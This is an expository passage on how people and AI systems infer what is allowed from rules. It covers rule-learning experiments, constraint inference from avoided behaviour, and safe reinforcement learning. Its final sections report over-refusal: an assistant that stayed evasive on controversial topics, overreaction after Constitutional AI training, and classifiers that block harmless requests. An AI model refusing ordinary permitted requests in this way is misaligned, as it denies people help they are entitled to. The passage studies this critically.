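Gaus and Nichols tested which default people infer from the rules they learn. Some participants learned only prohibitions and others only permissions, and all then judged cases that no rule covered. People who had learned prohibitions tended to infer natural liberty, the principle that whatever is not forbidden is allowed. People who had learned permissions tended to infer residual prohibition, the principle that whatever is not permitted is forbidden. The evidence for natural liberty was stronger. In the first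 two studies, with 114 and 49 participants, the prohibition group's answers differed significantly from chance but the permission group's did not.

A later study with 93 participants included a group that learned both prohibitions and permissions. That group's answers differed much more clearly from the permission group's than from the prohibition group's, so people seem to lean somewhat towards natural liberty, the assumption that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed, when the rules don't favour either default.

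One experiment involved rules about which mice could enter which barns. A participant explained that if the green barn were off limits, "there would be a rule specifying that". This participant, like the people in the experiment with Mozart and the falling rock, assumed that a helpful teacher had chosen what to mention.

*Unspoken Rules* (2018) reports the same pattern across several experiments, except that people were less inclined to infer that an act the rules didn't cover was permitted if it was potentially harmful. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) compared 115 adults with 120 children aged four to six. Both groups could infer defaults from rules, but until the age of five, children who had learned prohibitions were reluctant to treat new acts as permitted.

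Most adults who read a list of prohibitions therefore assume by default that anything unlisted is allowed, but they are still cautious about harm, even though the list states neither rule. A developer who writes a short list for human readers can rely on that caution, but experiments are needed to determine whether a trained model behaves with the same caution. The checklist that took almost no points off for an unwarranted, high-risk test shows that a scoring system may include no such caution.

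Gaus and Nichols defend natural liberty as the better default for an open society, because new circumstances constantly arise and people need freedom to explore them. The argument is strongest where mistakes are small and others can correct them. One of their footnotes illustrates a drawback of this default. In 1981, New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball of a cricket match to tie with Australia. The Australian captain told the bowler to roll the ball along the ground, so that the batsman could not hit it far enough. The rules permitted this because nobody had thought to prohibit it, but everyone saw at once that it was wrong, and the outcry drew in the Australian prime minister.

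### Learning a prohibition from what people avoid

Developers can try to infer some prohibitions from behaviour instead of writing them all down. This is called *constraint inference*. Suppose ten people walk across a park, and all of them go around a lawn that lies on the most direct route. If walkers would normally cross the lawn 80% of the time, the chance that all ten would avoid it is about one in ten million, so there is probably a reason, such as a rule against walking on the grass. The same ten people also avoid a swamp that would have doubled the length of their walk. If only 1% of walkers would cross the swamp when no rule forbids it, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten would, so avoiding it is almost no evidence of a rule.

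Avoidance is therefore informative only if the learner knows what people are trying to do and which options would have served them well. This is positive knowledge, and it makes non-observation more reliable here than it was for Dignāga's learner. Physicians' replies to worried parents never recommend waiting a week and are never in verse, but only the first absence is likely to reflect a prohibition. Even on the lawn, the evidence doesn't distinguish a rule from a shared preference, since people may have kept off the grass because it was wet.

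Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, infer prohibitions from examples of both good and bad behaviour. Their method learns a reward function that measures success at the task, and separate cost functions that each measure how badly an action violates one constraint. It then trains a policy to maximise reward while keeping each total cost below a set limit. Because reward and cost are separate, usefulness can't make up for danger, as it could if both counted towards a single score.

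Chua and colleagues tested the method in a text-based navigation game and report fewer violations after the dangerous areas moved. The demonstration is small, and a conversation has no map of dangerous areas. One of their examples also shows how hard it is to choose informative negatives. A user asks for the capital of France, and the bad reply says it is Berlin and calls the user an idiot. From this pair alone, a learner can't tell whether the reply is bad because it is false, because it is rude, or only because it is both. Two near misses, one false but polite and one rude but correct, would settle the question.

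### Harmless requests that look harmful

Systems that learn what to reject often reject too much. Researchers call it *over-refusal* when a chatbot refuses requests it should answer. Bai and colleagues saw a related problem in an earlier assistant, which often refused to discuss controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They traced this to its training comparisons. They had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two replies, and the crowdworkers rewarded evasive ones.

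In Constitutional AI, researchers trained an assistant to explain its objections instead of shutting the conversation down, and they report that it was almost never evasive. With too much training, however, the model responded too harshly or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, although the researchers judged this only by reading the replies. The new wording limited how far the model should go in avoiding harm, which a list of harms alone could not do.

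A classifier that screens requests needs similar limits. If it learns from harmful requests and a random selection of ordinary ones, it may treat the word "kill" as a sign of danger and block "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. A harmless example that closely resembles a harmful one corrects this mistake. Anthropic's later *constitutional classifiers* apply this idea with written rules that describe both permitted and forbidden content, and a language model generates training examples of each.

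The list's harmless examples matter so much because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it will correctly block 99 and wrongly block 4,995. If better harmless examples reduce the 5% to 0.5%, it will wrongly block only about 500. With more harmful examples, it could catch at most one more harmful request.
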